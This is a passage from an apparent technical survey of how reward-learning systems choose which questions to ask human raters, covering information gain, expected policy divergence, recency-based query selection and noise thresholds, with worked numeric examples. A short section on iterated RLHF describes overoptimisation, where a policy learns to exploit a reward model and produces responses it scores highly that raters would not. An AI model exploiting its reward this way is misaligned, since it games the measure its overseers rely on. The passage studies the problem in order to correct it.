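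The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of information gain, because volume removal tends to select hard questions. In simulations, raters made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on randomly selected ones. How easy the questions are also depends on how accurately the system models the rater. If the model underestimates rating noise, the system will ask questions that are harder than it predicts.

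The information gain rule also works when the reward isn't a weighted sum. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) derived a version for Gaussian processes and used it to teach a robot a form of mini-golf. Ten people each assigned their own scores to eight targets, and the robot had to learn from comparisons how hard and in which direction to hit the ball. After 15 questions chosen by information gain, the model correctly predicted 74% of a person's further answers, compared with 62% after 15 random questions. People rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 with information gain and 5.1 with random selection.

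Information gain remains the standard rule for learning rewards from comparisons, according to *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025). *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies information gain to neural-network reward models, for which a distribution over all the parameters is hard to compute.

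Other recent work changes the set of questions the rule can choose from. *CRED* (2026) generates new environments for the robot and paths that would be best under different candidate rewards. In a user study with six questions per task, the rewards it learned for a tabletop task had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended ones, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for the two other methods tested. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies information gain only to the features whose importance is still unclear, so the system asks no questions about the rest.

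### Accurate rewards and good behaviour

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the reward function equally, so in the earlier example it gives the highest score to the comparison of B and C, at about 0.56 bits, compared with 0.43 for A and C and 0.41 for A and B.

A related problem appears towards the end of learning. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) explains that, with a weighted-sum reward, information gain favours paths that score near zero on the current estimate of the rater's preferences. Once that estimate is nearly right, those paths also score near zero on the true preferences, so the rater keeps seeing mediocre options when the robot could already show good ones.

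A large gain in reward accuracy can also bring only a small improvement in behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier version of *CRED*, reports simulations in which its method cut the error in the learned rewards by 84% on a grid task and 97% on a street-map task, relative to the best alternative. The accuracy of the resulting policies rose by five percentage points on the grid task and one on the street-map task. The street-map policy had little room to improve because it was already about 90% accurate before the first answer. The designers had given it a strong preference for reaching the destination, which settled most decisions.

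For language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the share of pairs a reward model ranks correctly can be a poor guide to how quickly a policy improves. Suppose one reward model gives a good response 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the pair correctly, but training with the first changes the policy very slowly because its scores barely differ. For almost any two levels of accuracy, the proof constructs a reward model at each level and can make either one improve the policy much more slowly than the other by keeping its scores close together.

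The prompts used to measure accuracy also matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set with accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test set. Accuracy on RewardBench2 was much worse at predicting which reward model would produce the better language model, and the correlation was negative. A question that improves accuracy on prompts outside the training set may therefore do little for the policy.

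### Expected policy divergence

The rule that Daniel and colleagues added to the four classical ones is *expected policy divergence* (EPD), the expected difference between the next policy with the answer and the next policy without it. Olsthoorn (2017), in *Segmented active reward learning*, sets out the calculation for one candidate rollout:

1. The system updates the policy with the current reward model. This gives a baseline policy $\tilde\pi$.
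2. It imagines that the rater has given the rollout a particular rating $R$ and refits the reward model with that rating included.
3. It goes back to the original policy and updates it with the refitted reward model. This gives a different policy $\pi^*_R$.
4. It measures how far $\pi^*_R$ is from $\tilde\pi$.

Both updates start from the same policy and use the same rollouts, so any difference comes from the imagined rating. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as $\pi^*_R$ favours behaviour that $\tilde\pi$ makes rare. Since the system doesn't know the rating in advance, it averages over the ratings that the Gaussian process considers likely:

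$$\mathrm{EPD}(o)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\int\pi^*_R(\omega)\log\frac{\pi^*_R(\omega)}{\tilde\pi(\omega)}\,d\omega\right],$$

where $\omega$ stands for the robot's control settings.

An exact average would require a new reward model and policy for every possible rating. Daniel and colleagues instead use *sigma points*, a few values that represent a whole distribution. For a predicted rating with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, these are $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu-\sigma$. A rating that matches the prediction leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the system can skip $\mu$ and use only two imagined ratings per rollout. To avoid reacting to the rater's inconsistency, it can also move both ratings closer to $\mu$ by the standard deviation of the rating noise.

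The integral causes numerical trouble when a policy has more than about 20 parameters. In that case the system compares the weights that the two updates give to the rollouts. If these are $\gamma^*_i$ and $\tilde\gamma_i$, the divergence is approximately

$$\sum_i\gamma^*_i\log\frac{\gamma^*_i}{\tilde\gamma_i}.$$

Suppose three grasps have predicted scores of 900, 800 and 300. With the earlier weighting rule and $\eta=100$, their weights are 73%, 27% and 0.2%. The standard deviation is 100 for the second grasp and 200 for the third. For simplicity, assume that a rating fully replaces the prediction for its own grasp and does not change the other two.

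If the second grasp is rated 900, its weight rises from 27% to 50%, and if it is rated 700, its weight falls to 12%. The average divergence is about 0.09. If the third grasp is rated 500, its weight becomes 1.3%, and if it is rated 100, its weight becomes almost zero. The average divergence is 0.008. The system would learn more about the reward function by asking about the third grasp, but the answer would hardly change what the hand does next.

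The system asks a question only if its EPD reaches a threshold $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.02$, it would ask about the second grasp but not the third. Daniel and colleagues used thresholds from 0.001 to 0.02 on different tasks, so the right value is hard to know in advance.

### Tests of EPD

Daniel and colleagues compared EPD with probability of improvement, the rule that had needed the fewest ratings in their earlier tests. On the reaching task with the five-link arm, they adjusted the thresholds so that both rules led to similar rewards, and EPD needed fewer queries. With EPD, the system made more of its queries early on and stopped after about 400 rollouts, when the policy had stopped improving. With probability of improvement, it kept making queries, because that rule can't detect when further ratings won't affect the policy. Lifting the restrictions on which rollouts the system could ask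 about nearly doubled the number of queries under probability of improvement but barely changed it under EPD.

The difference was larger in a simulated task where a motor had to swing a hanging pendulum upright. EPD achieved a slightly higher reward with less than half as many queries. However, this reward could be learned from a few ratings, because the reward model received a single feature and the simulated rater's score was that feature plus noise. A rule that doesn't consider the policy could therefore easily use more queries than necessary.

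On a real pendulum with a human rater, the robot learned the swing in all three trials, using about eight queries on average. The researchers gave the reward model a second feature, the energy of the pole, because the right amount of energy is hard to specify by hand but easy to learn from ratings. They did not run probability of improvement on the real pendulum, so the evidence for the savings comes only from simulation.

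They also tried ways to estimate EPD that take different amounts of computing. Learning took the fewest queries when EPD was estimated from both sigma points or from the pessimistic rating $\mu-\sigma$ alone. It took more queries with the optimistic rating $\mu+\sigma$ alone. Using ten randomly drawn ratings also worked well but took more computing.

EPD's basic weakness is that it measures how much the policy changes rather than how much it improves. If two different grasps are equally good, a rating that shifts most of the weight from one to the other changes the policy a great deal without improving it. EPD also accounts for only the next update, so an answer with a high EPD may soon stop mattering.

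Computation also limits the method. With 15 rollouts in a batch and two sigma points for each, choosing one question requires 30 reward model refits and 30 policy updates. This is feasible with a small Gaussian process but would take far too long with a large neural network.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) also calculates the effect of an answer before asking for it. Its rule, Boundary Lookahead, simulates the result of trying a policy and updates two models, one of what the policy does and one of what the rater wants. It then favours the trial that should best settle which outcomes the rater would prefer to a reference outcome. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) drops the reward model and chooses which rewards to collect by their effect on the learned policy.

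### Information-directed reward learning

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking only about differences between policies that could still be the best. In its example, a robot has four moves to collect food on a grid containing a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and it doesn't know how much a person likes each. Only two routes are worth considering. Both pass the cherry and miss the pear, but one ends at the apple and the other at the corn. The robot can choose the better route by asking only about the apple and the corn, while a rule that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

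The method chooses a query in two steps. It first finds the two candidate policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain:

$$(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\big),$$

where $G(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. It then asks the question that should reveal most about that difference:

$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,q\big),$$

where $I$ is the information gain from the answer $q$.

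In the food example, the difference in value between the routes is the apple's value minus the corn's. If the robot's estimates are independent and each has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple cuts that variance to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then cuts it to 0. A rating of the cherry leaves it at 2, even if the robot is very uncertain about the cherry's value.

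The system finds the candidate policies with Thompson sampling, training a policy for each reward function it draws. This focuses the questions on policies that might be best, but takes a lot of computation.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method with simulated raters. In one experiment, a swimming robot and a four-legged one had to move along a corridor and stop at a target. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings.

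| Rule | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information-directed, candidates updated after every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information-directed, candidates trained once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because both methods spread queries over the whole corridor. Information-directed learning first queried positions near the start, then more distant ones as the policy learned to travel further. It produced much better policies, even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

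The full version needed about 40 hours for each task, compared with two or three hours for the other rules. Training the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot, but increased regret. A person can give 20 ratings in a few minutes, so the extra computing is worthwhile only when ratings are very expensive, for example when each needs a specialist or a trial on real equipment.

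The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving task, information gain about the reward did nearly as well. In standard robot-control tasks with neural-network reward models and 1,400 comparisons, information-directed learning was better on average but worse than random selection on a few tasks. Information-directed learning also outperformed EPD on small grids, but EPD was too slow to include in the corridor or robot-control tests.

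### When the two goals diverge

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares learning the reward with learning a good policy. Its system asks a person for a demonstration from a chosen starting point instead of a rating. One rule for choosing that point maximises information about the reward, and another, PAC-EIG, maximises information about where the current policy makes serious mistakes.

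The results depended on how much of the environment mattered to the policy. On a 100-square grid with only two possible starting squares, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited squares reached zero regret within 50 queries, well ahead of the reward-based rule. Without these weights, PAC-EIG did only about as well as the reward-based rule. On a 64-square grid where the policy could start anywhere, both rules did equally well on both goals. If nearly every part of the reward function affects some decision, learning only the relevant parts helps little.

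Bajgar and colleagues also prove that PAC-EIG will eventually find a policy whose regret is probably small, the first such guarantee for imperfect demonstrators. The guarantee is far too loose for planning a budget. For 100 squares, four actions and a 10% chance of failure, their upper bound is more than two billion demonstrations.

An older rule, which requests demonstrations wherever the person's next action is hardest to predict, failed completely in one of their tests. One square was a "jail" where every action had the same result, so a person would choose at random, and the system kept requesting demonstrations from that square forever. Like volume removal, the rule did not distinguish noise in the person's choices from the model's uncertainty.

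*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of questioning beyond small grids. In a simulated moon landing, a rule based on information about the reward and a rule based on the risk of high regret both did much better than random selection.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Doubling every weight in a reward function doesn't change which path is best, and many other changes make no practical difference either. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore let the designer decide when two reward functions count as equivalent. The designer supplies a function $f(R_w,R_{w'})$ that measures how well two rewards agree in the respects that matter. The system asks

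$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid q}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]\Big],$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are two independent draws from the system's beliefs after the answer $q$. The true reward is unknown, so one draw takes its place. A good question leaves only candidates that agree with one another.

Suppose there are four equally likely reward functions. Under $R_1$ and $R_2$ the robot should turn left, and under $R_3$ and $R_4$ it should turn right. One question separates $R_1$ and $R_3$ from $R_2$ and $R_4$, and another separates $R_1$ and $R_2$ from $R_3$ and $R_4$. If the rater makes no mistakes, each question yields 1 bit, so the two tie on information gain. Now let $f$ be 1 if two reward functions call for the same turn and 0 otherwise. The first question scores 0.5, because either answer leaves left and right equally likely to be correct, while the second scores 1.

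Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their rule, in which only the exact parameters count. They tried three other measures of how alike two rewards are: whether they predict the same answers from a rater, whether they rank paths similarly, and the EPIC distance between them, which ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. The rule avoids most of the computation that earlier methods need, because candidate rewards are drawn once per query and these measures don't require a new policy for each candidate. By contrast, a rule that Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2020 uses queries with two paths, each the best under one plausible reward but poor under another, and requires finding the best path for every reward considered.

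*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) similarly defines the information gain of an answer relative to the application the reward will be used for.

### When the task changes

If we ask only what the current decision requires, we may have to ask more questions later. If someone removes a wall from the food grid and the robot can reach the pear, the two answers it got about apples and corn are no longer enough to determine the best route. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward model for use in other environments, and suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead.

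The measure of agreement in Ellis and colleagues' rule can do this because it can compare rewards on the situations where the robot will work. They tested the rule on a simulated robot that had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. The questions showed one model of robot arm, but the reward was meant for another. In a test on text, the questions compared Reddit comments about pets, and the system then judged the quality of comments about philosophy. The new rule outperformed information gain on both tasks.

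The researchers tested only with simulated raters, and they judged the learned rewards by their measures of agreement instead of training policies with them. The designer also has to know roughly where the reward will be used. Otherwise, learning the whole function may be the safer use of a query budget, since a question that seems unnecessary for one task may help decide what to do in the next.

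## Asking only about recent behaviour

Expected policy divergence (EPD) avoids questions whose answers wouldn't change the policy, but it takes a lot of compute. Researchers can pursue the same aim with much less compute by asking only about *on-policy* rollouts, which the current policy produced, or about rollouts recent enough to be nearly on-policy.

Asking only about recent behaviour suits learning algorithms that change a policy in small steps. A rating of an early failure can still make the reward model more accurate, but it hardly affects a policy that no longer fails in that way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests favouring on-policy rollouts for this reason.

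Unless a system restricts its questions to recent behaviour, most of them will be about old behaviour. Suppose it has stored 100 rollouts, and the latest 10 resemble what the policy does now. The 100 rollouts form 4,950 pairs. Only 45 of these (about 0.9%) contain two recent rollouts. Another 900 (18%) contain one recent rollout and one old one, and the remaining 81% contain two old ones. If the system draws 100 pairs at random for the rater to compare, about one will contain two recent rollouts.

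On-policy learning algorithms avoid the problem because they discard each batch of rollouts soon after using it, so there are no old rollouts to ask about. But they need much more interaction with the environment than algorithms that store and reuse old rollouts. Algorithms that reuse rollouts also need a rule for choosing which ones to show the rater.

### Lifting the limit on the simulated arm

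On the reaching task, Daniel and colleagues asked new questions only about the latest round of rollouts and stopped each round's questions at the first repeat. These restrictions nearly halved the number of queries under probability of improvement but made little difference under EPD.

We can't credit the history limit alone with this saving, because the researchers lifted both limits together and a separate test had already shown that the rule against repeats saves many queries by itself. They also changed the noise threshold for probability of improvement. The system asks a question only if the ratio of its uncertainty about the rating to the rating noise is high enough, and the required ratio was 1.1 with the limits and 1.5 without them. A higher threshold blocks more questions, so with equal thresholds, lifting the limits would probably have more than doubled the number of queries.

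Lifting the limits also improved the arm's performance under both rules. The extra ratings could explain the gain under probability of improvement, but not under EPD, which used the same threshold as before and about the same number of queries. So some of the questions the limits had ruled out were probably worth asking, since an old rollout can be useful if it resembles one the policy is about to produce.

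### Query-policy alignment

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) drops the acquisition function and chooses comparisons by how recent the behaviour is. The paper set out to explain why elaborate rules for choosing comparisons had often done little better than random selection when researchers trained simulated robots. Hu and colleagues argue that these rules, like random selection, often select behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

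They first showed this with a point that had to cross a square from one corner to the other. The rater made eight comparisons between five-step clips. Random selection and selection by ensemble disagreement typically picked clips from parts of the square that the current policy didn't visit. Selection from recent rollouts picked clips from the current route, and the point learned to reach its goal much faster.

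The full method, query-policy alignment, works as follows:

1. The policy practises. The system puts each rollout in a large store and in a small one that holds only the ten most recent.
2. At intervals, the system draws pairs of 50-step clips at random from the small store, and the rater compares them.
3. It cuts each pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same answer, then refits a single reward model.
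4. It uses the new reward model to rescore everything in the large store.
5. It updates the policy with experience drawn half from the large store and half from the small one.

Hu and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for this design. Let $Q$ be the true long-run value of an action under the current policy and $\hat Q$ the system's estimate. If the reward model's average error is at most $\epsilon$ on the behaviour that the current policy produces, then on that same behaviour

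$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|Q-\hat Q\big|\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and $\alpha$ is the error from estimating long-run values. With $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1 to the error in long-run value. Errors about behaviour that the policy never produces don't appear in the formula.

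However, the argument shows only that the system can evaluate what the policy already does. To improve the policy, the system must also judge actions that the policy rarely takes.

### Results on nine simulated tasks

Six of the test tasks involved walking, running or standing, and three involved opening or unlocking a door or drawer. A simulated rater always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Hu and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021 that uses the same learning algorithm, and with SURF, which adds automatic answers for pairs where the reward model is confident. PEBBLE and SURF both chose questions based on how much three reward models disagreed. The table shows averages over five runs, with total reward for the first two robots and success rate for the door.

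| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | Query-policy alignment | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
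| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

On the walking task, 60 comparisons with query-policy alignment led to a better policy than 150 with PEBBLE. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at 150 comparisons SURF did nearly as well.

The door and drawer tasks provide weaker evidence. The success rate for unlocking a door was 80% with query-policy alignment and 74% with PEBBLE, but the standard deviation was about 38 percentage points for each. The definition of "recent" was also looser in these tasks, because the small store held 30 or 60 rollouts instead of 10. PEBBLE chose its questions from the last 100.

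Hu and colleagues added the method's components to PEBBLE one at a time. Asking about recent behaviour helped, but the method reached its full performance only when it also used the half-and-half mix of experience. Cutting clips into shorter ones usually helped too. In a separate test on three of the walking and running tasks, they changed only the choice of questions. PEBBLE's usual questions showed behaviour that was unlikely under the current policy, and switching to recent clips improved performance considerably.

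They also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store, in case older behaviour included something good that the policy was missing. Performance on the walking and running tasks got worse. Because the system drew these questions at random, it could find good old behaviour only by luck. The test shows that random questions about past behaviour are less useful than random questions about present behaviour. Carefully chosen questions about the past might still help, as the results with EPD suggest.

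Making the small store even smaller didn't reliably help. When it held only five rollouts, the clips in a pair were more likely to resemble each other. When it held 50, the method no longer helped with the four-legged robot. Even ten rollouts can be few for a large batch of questions. The four-legged tasks used 100 comparisons per round, so the system took 200 clips from ten rollouts, an average of 20 from each.

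A simulated rater can detect the smallest difference in reward, so tests that use one don't show how hard such similar clips are for people to compare. Hu and colleagues ran one small test with human answers, in which two team members made 100 comparisons for a running robot. Query-policy alignment again did better than PEBBLE. The raters could skip difficult pairs, though, and skipped pairs didn't count towards the budget, so the number of answers understates the human effort.

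A later comparison is less favourable. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, tested query-policy alignment and PEBBLE on six robot-arm tasks, using a simulated rater and five runs per task. After a million training steps, both methods had an average success rate of 53%. Query-policy alignment did better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%), but worse at closing a window (26% against 60%) and unlocking a door (28% against 52%). The benefit of asking about recent behaviour seems to depend heavily on the task, and the evidence for it is much better for walking and running than for handling objects.

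### Too little variety

Rollouts from the same policy tend to look alike, so comparing two of them may teach the system little, and a human rater may be unable to tell them apart.

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people can't choose between similar behaviours. Five people each watched 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot and said which was closer to a target body height and tilt. For the most similar pairs, they answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. Everyone could decide once the difference exceeded 0.4 on the researchers' scale. An answer took about seven seconds on average, so a recency rule that produces many undecidable pairs can waste a good deal of a rater's time.

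DAPPER therefore trains a new policy from scratch in every round and compares its rollouts with those of earlier policies. A second model, fitted to the "can't decide" answers, predicts which pairs people can tell apart. It helps choose the questions and rewards the new policy for behaving differently from the old ones.

In simulation, DAPPER reached the target behaviour with fewer queries than methods that compared rollouts from a single policy. When the simulated rater could detect only large differences, the single-policy methods didn't reach the target within 2,000 queries. DAPPER kept an advantage even when the rater could tell every pair apart, because policies trained from scratch differ more than successive versions of one policy. However, DAPPER needs more computing time because it trains a new policy for every ten queries.

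Every question in DAPPER still includes a rollout from the newest policy. In the store of 100 rollouts, these questions would be among the 900 mixed pairs that a strict recency rule excludes. But mixed pairs can be too easy. The system can usually predict that a firm grasp will beat an early failure, so it learns little from asking a rater.

Recency can also be one criterion among several instead of a strict limit. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DUO, a method from Feng and colleagues (2025) that chooses pairs that are close to the current policy, informative and varied.

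### Lost exploration

If the rater sees only what the policy has just done, the reward model may never learn that something else would be better. Hu and colleagues reply that exploring new behaviour is different from exploring old questions. Their learning algorithm gives the policy a bonus for acting unpredictably, so new behaviour keeps entering the small store. Performance fell when they removed the bonus, so a recency rule relies on the learning algorithm to supply variety.

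Ni and colleagues tied exploration to the rater's answers by giving the policy a bonus for reaching situations that resemble those in the answers but that it has seldom visited. Their method also selects pairs of clips in which the robot moves a lot and in clearly different directions, so that people can compare them easily. Adding both changes to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%, without restricting questions to the newest rollouts.

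Some questions are important even though they are unrelated to what the policy is currently learning. Hu and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a robot that is learning to pick up blocks while its overseer gives it feedback about not harming people. This feedback doesn't help the robot grasp a block, but without it the reward model would have no basis for penalising dangerous movements if the policy later started making them. A strict recency rule would exclude questions about harm until the robot's recent behaviour had already put someone at risk.

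### A reward model that works only nearby

A reward model that trains one policy well can fail to train another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated running robot in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained a policy and a reward model together, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. Across runs, they varied the first policy's total training from one million to eight million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same.

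As the first policy trained for longer, it improved, but the new policies got worse. The comparisons mostly showed good running in a training run of eight million steps, but ranged from poor to good in one of one million. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model in the long runs had too few examples of the stages between bad and good running, which a new policy has to learn first.

A recency rule could produce the same imbalance, because it concentrates questions on whatever the policy is currently doing. The imbalance matters if the developers want to reuse the reward model to train a larger policy, switch to a different learning algorithm or start again after a failure. Developers who need only one policy for one environment can largely ignore it, since they can keep the policy and discard the reward model.

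The researchers could see what went wrong in a second environment. A robot received a reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, so the training data contained little about the outer one. Some reward models gave parts of the outer room very high scores by accident, and new policies sent the robot there. Averaging five reward models lowered these scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the one trained alongside the reward model.

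A Gaussian process is less prone to this fault because its prediction returns to the starting average far from any rating, instead of shooting up. This may have helped Daniel and colleagues' robot hand learn to grasp the pestle from the box ratings.

### Keeping old answers

A system that asks only about recent behaviour can still use the rater's earlier answers. Daniel et al. and Hu et al. both restrict the questions this way but keep every answer for refitting the reward model.

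Keeping old ratings protects the reward model against forgetting. Suppose the robot hand now grips the box firmly and the system refits its reward model only to ratings of firm grasps. Those ratings contain no evidence that dropping the box is bad. If the policy drifts back towards loose grips, the new model will not correct it until the rater has answered the same questions again. In a Gaussian process, old ratings do little harm, because they barely affect predictions for very different grasps. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so old ratings could in principle make it less accurate on recent behaviour.

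Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this with language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In *iterated RLHF*, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, fit a new reward model and train the policy again. The aim is to correct *overoptimisation*, in which the policy produces responses that the reward model scores highly but a rater would not. The rater sees those responses in the new comparisons.

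The researchers ran four rounds with comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the rater, while the reward models under test had 70 million. The team tried three ways of choosing the training data:

| Data for the fourth reward model | Comparisons used |
|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 |
| Equal sample from each round | 1,000 |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 |

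Pooling everything, using the equal sample, and using the latest round alone all produced much better policies than a single round did. Pooling was best, especially when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point, and the equal sample did slightly better than the latest round alone. The same order had already appeared in the second round.

The latest round and the equal sample contain the same number of answers, so the small difference between them reflects the age of the answers. Pooling does better than the equal sample because it has four times as many answers, so old answers helped here mainly by adding data. By the fourth round the rater had answered all 4,000 questions under every strategy, and using only the latest round discarded three quarters of the answers. The only drawback of pooling is computing time, which grows with each round.

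The evidence about age is thinner than the evidence about quantity, since the latest-round strategy had four runs and the others had eight. The policy also restarted from its original starting point in every round, so each new reward model had to guide it from the beginning, as with the new policies in McKinney and colleagues' experiment. Early answers are useful for that. They might matter less to a policy that continues from where it stopped, but Wolf and colleagues found that such policies often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit an early reward model.

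### Answers that are no longer true

The simulated rater in these experiments never changed its preferences, so an answer from the first round was as correct as one from the last. Real raters can change their objective, like the person who set out to brighten a photograph and came to prefer warmth. A company that collects comparisons over several years may also replace its raters. An old answer can then be wrong about current preferences, even if it is about behaviour the policy still produces.

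Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give old answers less weight instead of deleting them. Their version of DPO multiplies the training loss for each comparison by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1},$$

where $T$ is the present time step, $t$ is the step at which the rater answered, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the discount factor above). With $\gamma=0.95$, the newest answer has a weight of 1, an answer 20 steps older has a weight of 0.36, and one 50 steps older has a weight of 0.08. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

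The researchers simulated changing preferences by switching, suddenly or gradually, between reward models when they labelled the data. They also used survey answers from different groups of people to represent different times. The weighted method did significantly better than ordinary DPO when preferences changed and about as well when they didn't. But replacing one rater with another is a much cleaner change than most real changes, and these tests don't show how quickly real preferences shift.

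Down-weighting old answers can leave too little data when the budget is small. If a system has 100 answers, one from each step, and $\gamma$ is 0.95, their weights add up to only about 20. It also discounts every old answer at the same rate. If raters have come to prefer shorter responses but still dislike factual errors, their old answers about errors lose weight along with those about length.

Repeating some old questions would give more direct evidence of change, but rating noise makes the results hard to interpret. A rater who picks the better option 75% of the time will give two different answers to the same question 37.5% of the time, even if their preferences haven't changed.

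## Rules for repeating, skipping, batching and stopping questions

An acquisition function always ranks some question first, even when no answer would be worth the rater's time. The ranking also doesn't determine whether to ask a question twice, how many to send at once or when to stop. Separate rules cover these decisions and can affect the number of queries as much as the acquisition function does.

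### The no-repeat rule

After each batch of rollouts, Daniel and colleagues' system chose its questions as follows:

1. The acquisition function scores the latest rollouts together with every outcome that already has a rating.
2. If a new rollout comes top and the model is uncertain enough about it, the robot repeats it for the rater. The system then refits the reward model and goes back to step 1.
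3. If an outcome with a rating comes top, the system asks nothing more until the next batch.

Without step 3, the system would pass over the rated outcome and ask about the best new rollout. Suppose the best score so far is 900. The model now predicts a score of 880 for the rated grasp, with a standard deviation of 25, and 800 for the most promising new grasp, with a standard deviation of 60. The probability of improvement is 21% for the rated grasp and 5% for the new one, so the no-repeat rule ends the round and avoids asking about a grasp that is probably worse.

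Daniel and colleagues tried both versions on the simulated arm, using probability of improvement. The arm ended up performing equally well with both, but the no-repeat rule needed considerably fewer ratings.

The rule works because the system chooses from a list. In a search over continuous settings, a point beside a rated one is slightly more uncertain than the rated one, so the search would hardly ever pick the same point twice.

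An already rated outcome can also rank first because its rating was a fluke. A second rating would be useful, but the no-repeat rule forbids it and blocks every other question in that round. The next batch of rollouts limits the effect.

### The noise threshold

The uncertainty test in step 2 compares the predicted standard deviation of a rating with the standard deviation of the rating noise. The system asks only if the ratio exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Since the predicted variance includes the noise, the ratio is always at least 1. If $v$ is the model variance and $\sigma_n^2$ the noise variance, the condition is

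$$\frac{\sqrt{v+\sigma_n^2}}{\sigma_n}>\lambda,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v>(\lambda^2-1)\,\sigma_n^2.$$

Small changes in $\lambda$ therefore greatly change how much model uncertainty a question needs. The table shows this and the results on the simulated arm.

| Threshold $\lambda$ | Model variance needed, as a multiple of the noise variance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.21 | Stable performance |
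| 1.3 | 0.69 | Stable performance |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | Moderately worse, with about half as many queries as at 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | Clearer loss of performance |

With much larger thresholds, the arm failed to learn the task. One reason is that the ratio is highest before any ratings come in. In the earlier grasp example, with a starting variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the ratio starts at 2.24, so a threshold of 3 would block even the first question. The ratio for a grasp falls to 1.34 after one rating of that grasp and to 1.20 after two.

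Daniel and colleagues nevertheless used a threshold of 3 for the real robot hand, which learned to grasp the box. The ratio has a much higher ceiling when scores vary widely compared with the noise. With a starting standard deviation of 300 and a noise standard deviation of 20, it starts at 15. A threshold that suits one task may therefore be useless on another. The system also has to estimate the noise from a handful of ratings, and an overestimate has the same effect as raising the threshold.

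Anyone implementing the rule should follow the formula in the paper's text, because the pseudocode divides by the noise variance instead of its square root. With that error, a threshold of 1.1 would require a predicted standard deviation above 440 instead of 22 on the arm, where the noise had a standard deviation of 20.

The rule also assumes that every item is equally noisy, which is doubtful when the choice is close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of language-model responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if their original preference had been strong, but only 58.6% if it had been slight. Assuming the same noise for every pair would make questions about close pairs look more useful than they are.

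Raters can choose to skip some questions themselves. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that the two items in a pair often looked identical to people when ensemble disagreement was highest. The researchers let raters skip such pairs and mixed in more randomly chosen ones. Skipping avoids a noisy answer, but the rater has still spent time watching the pair.

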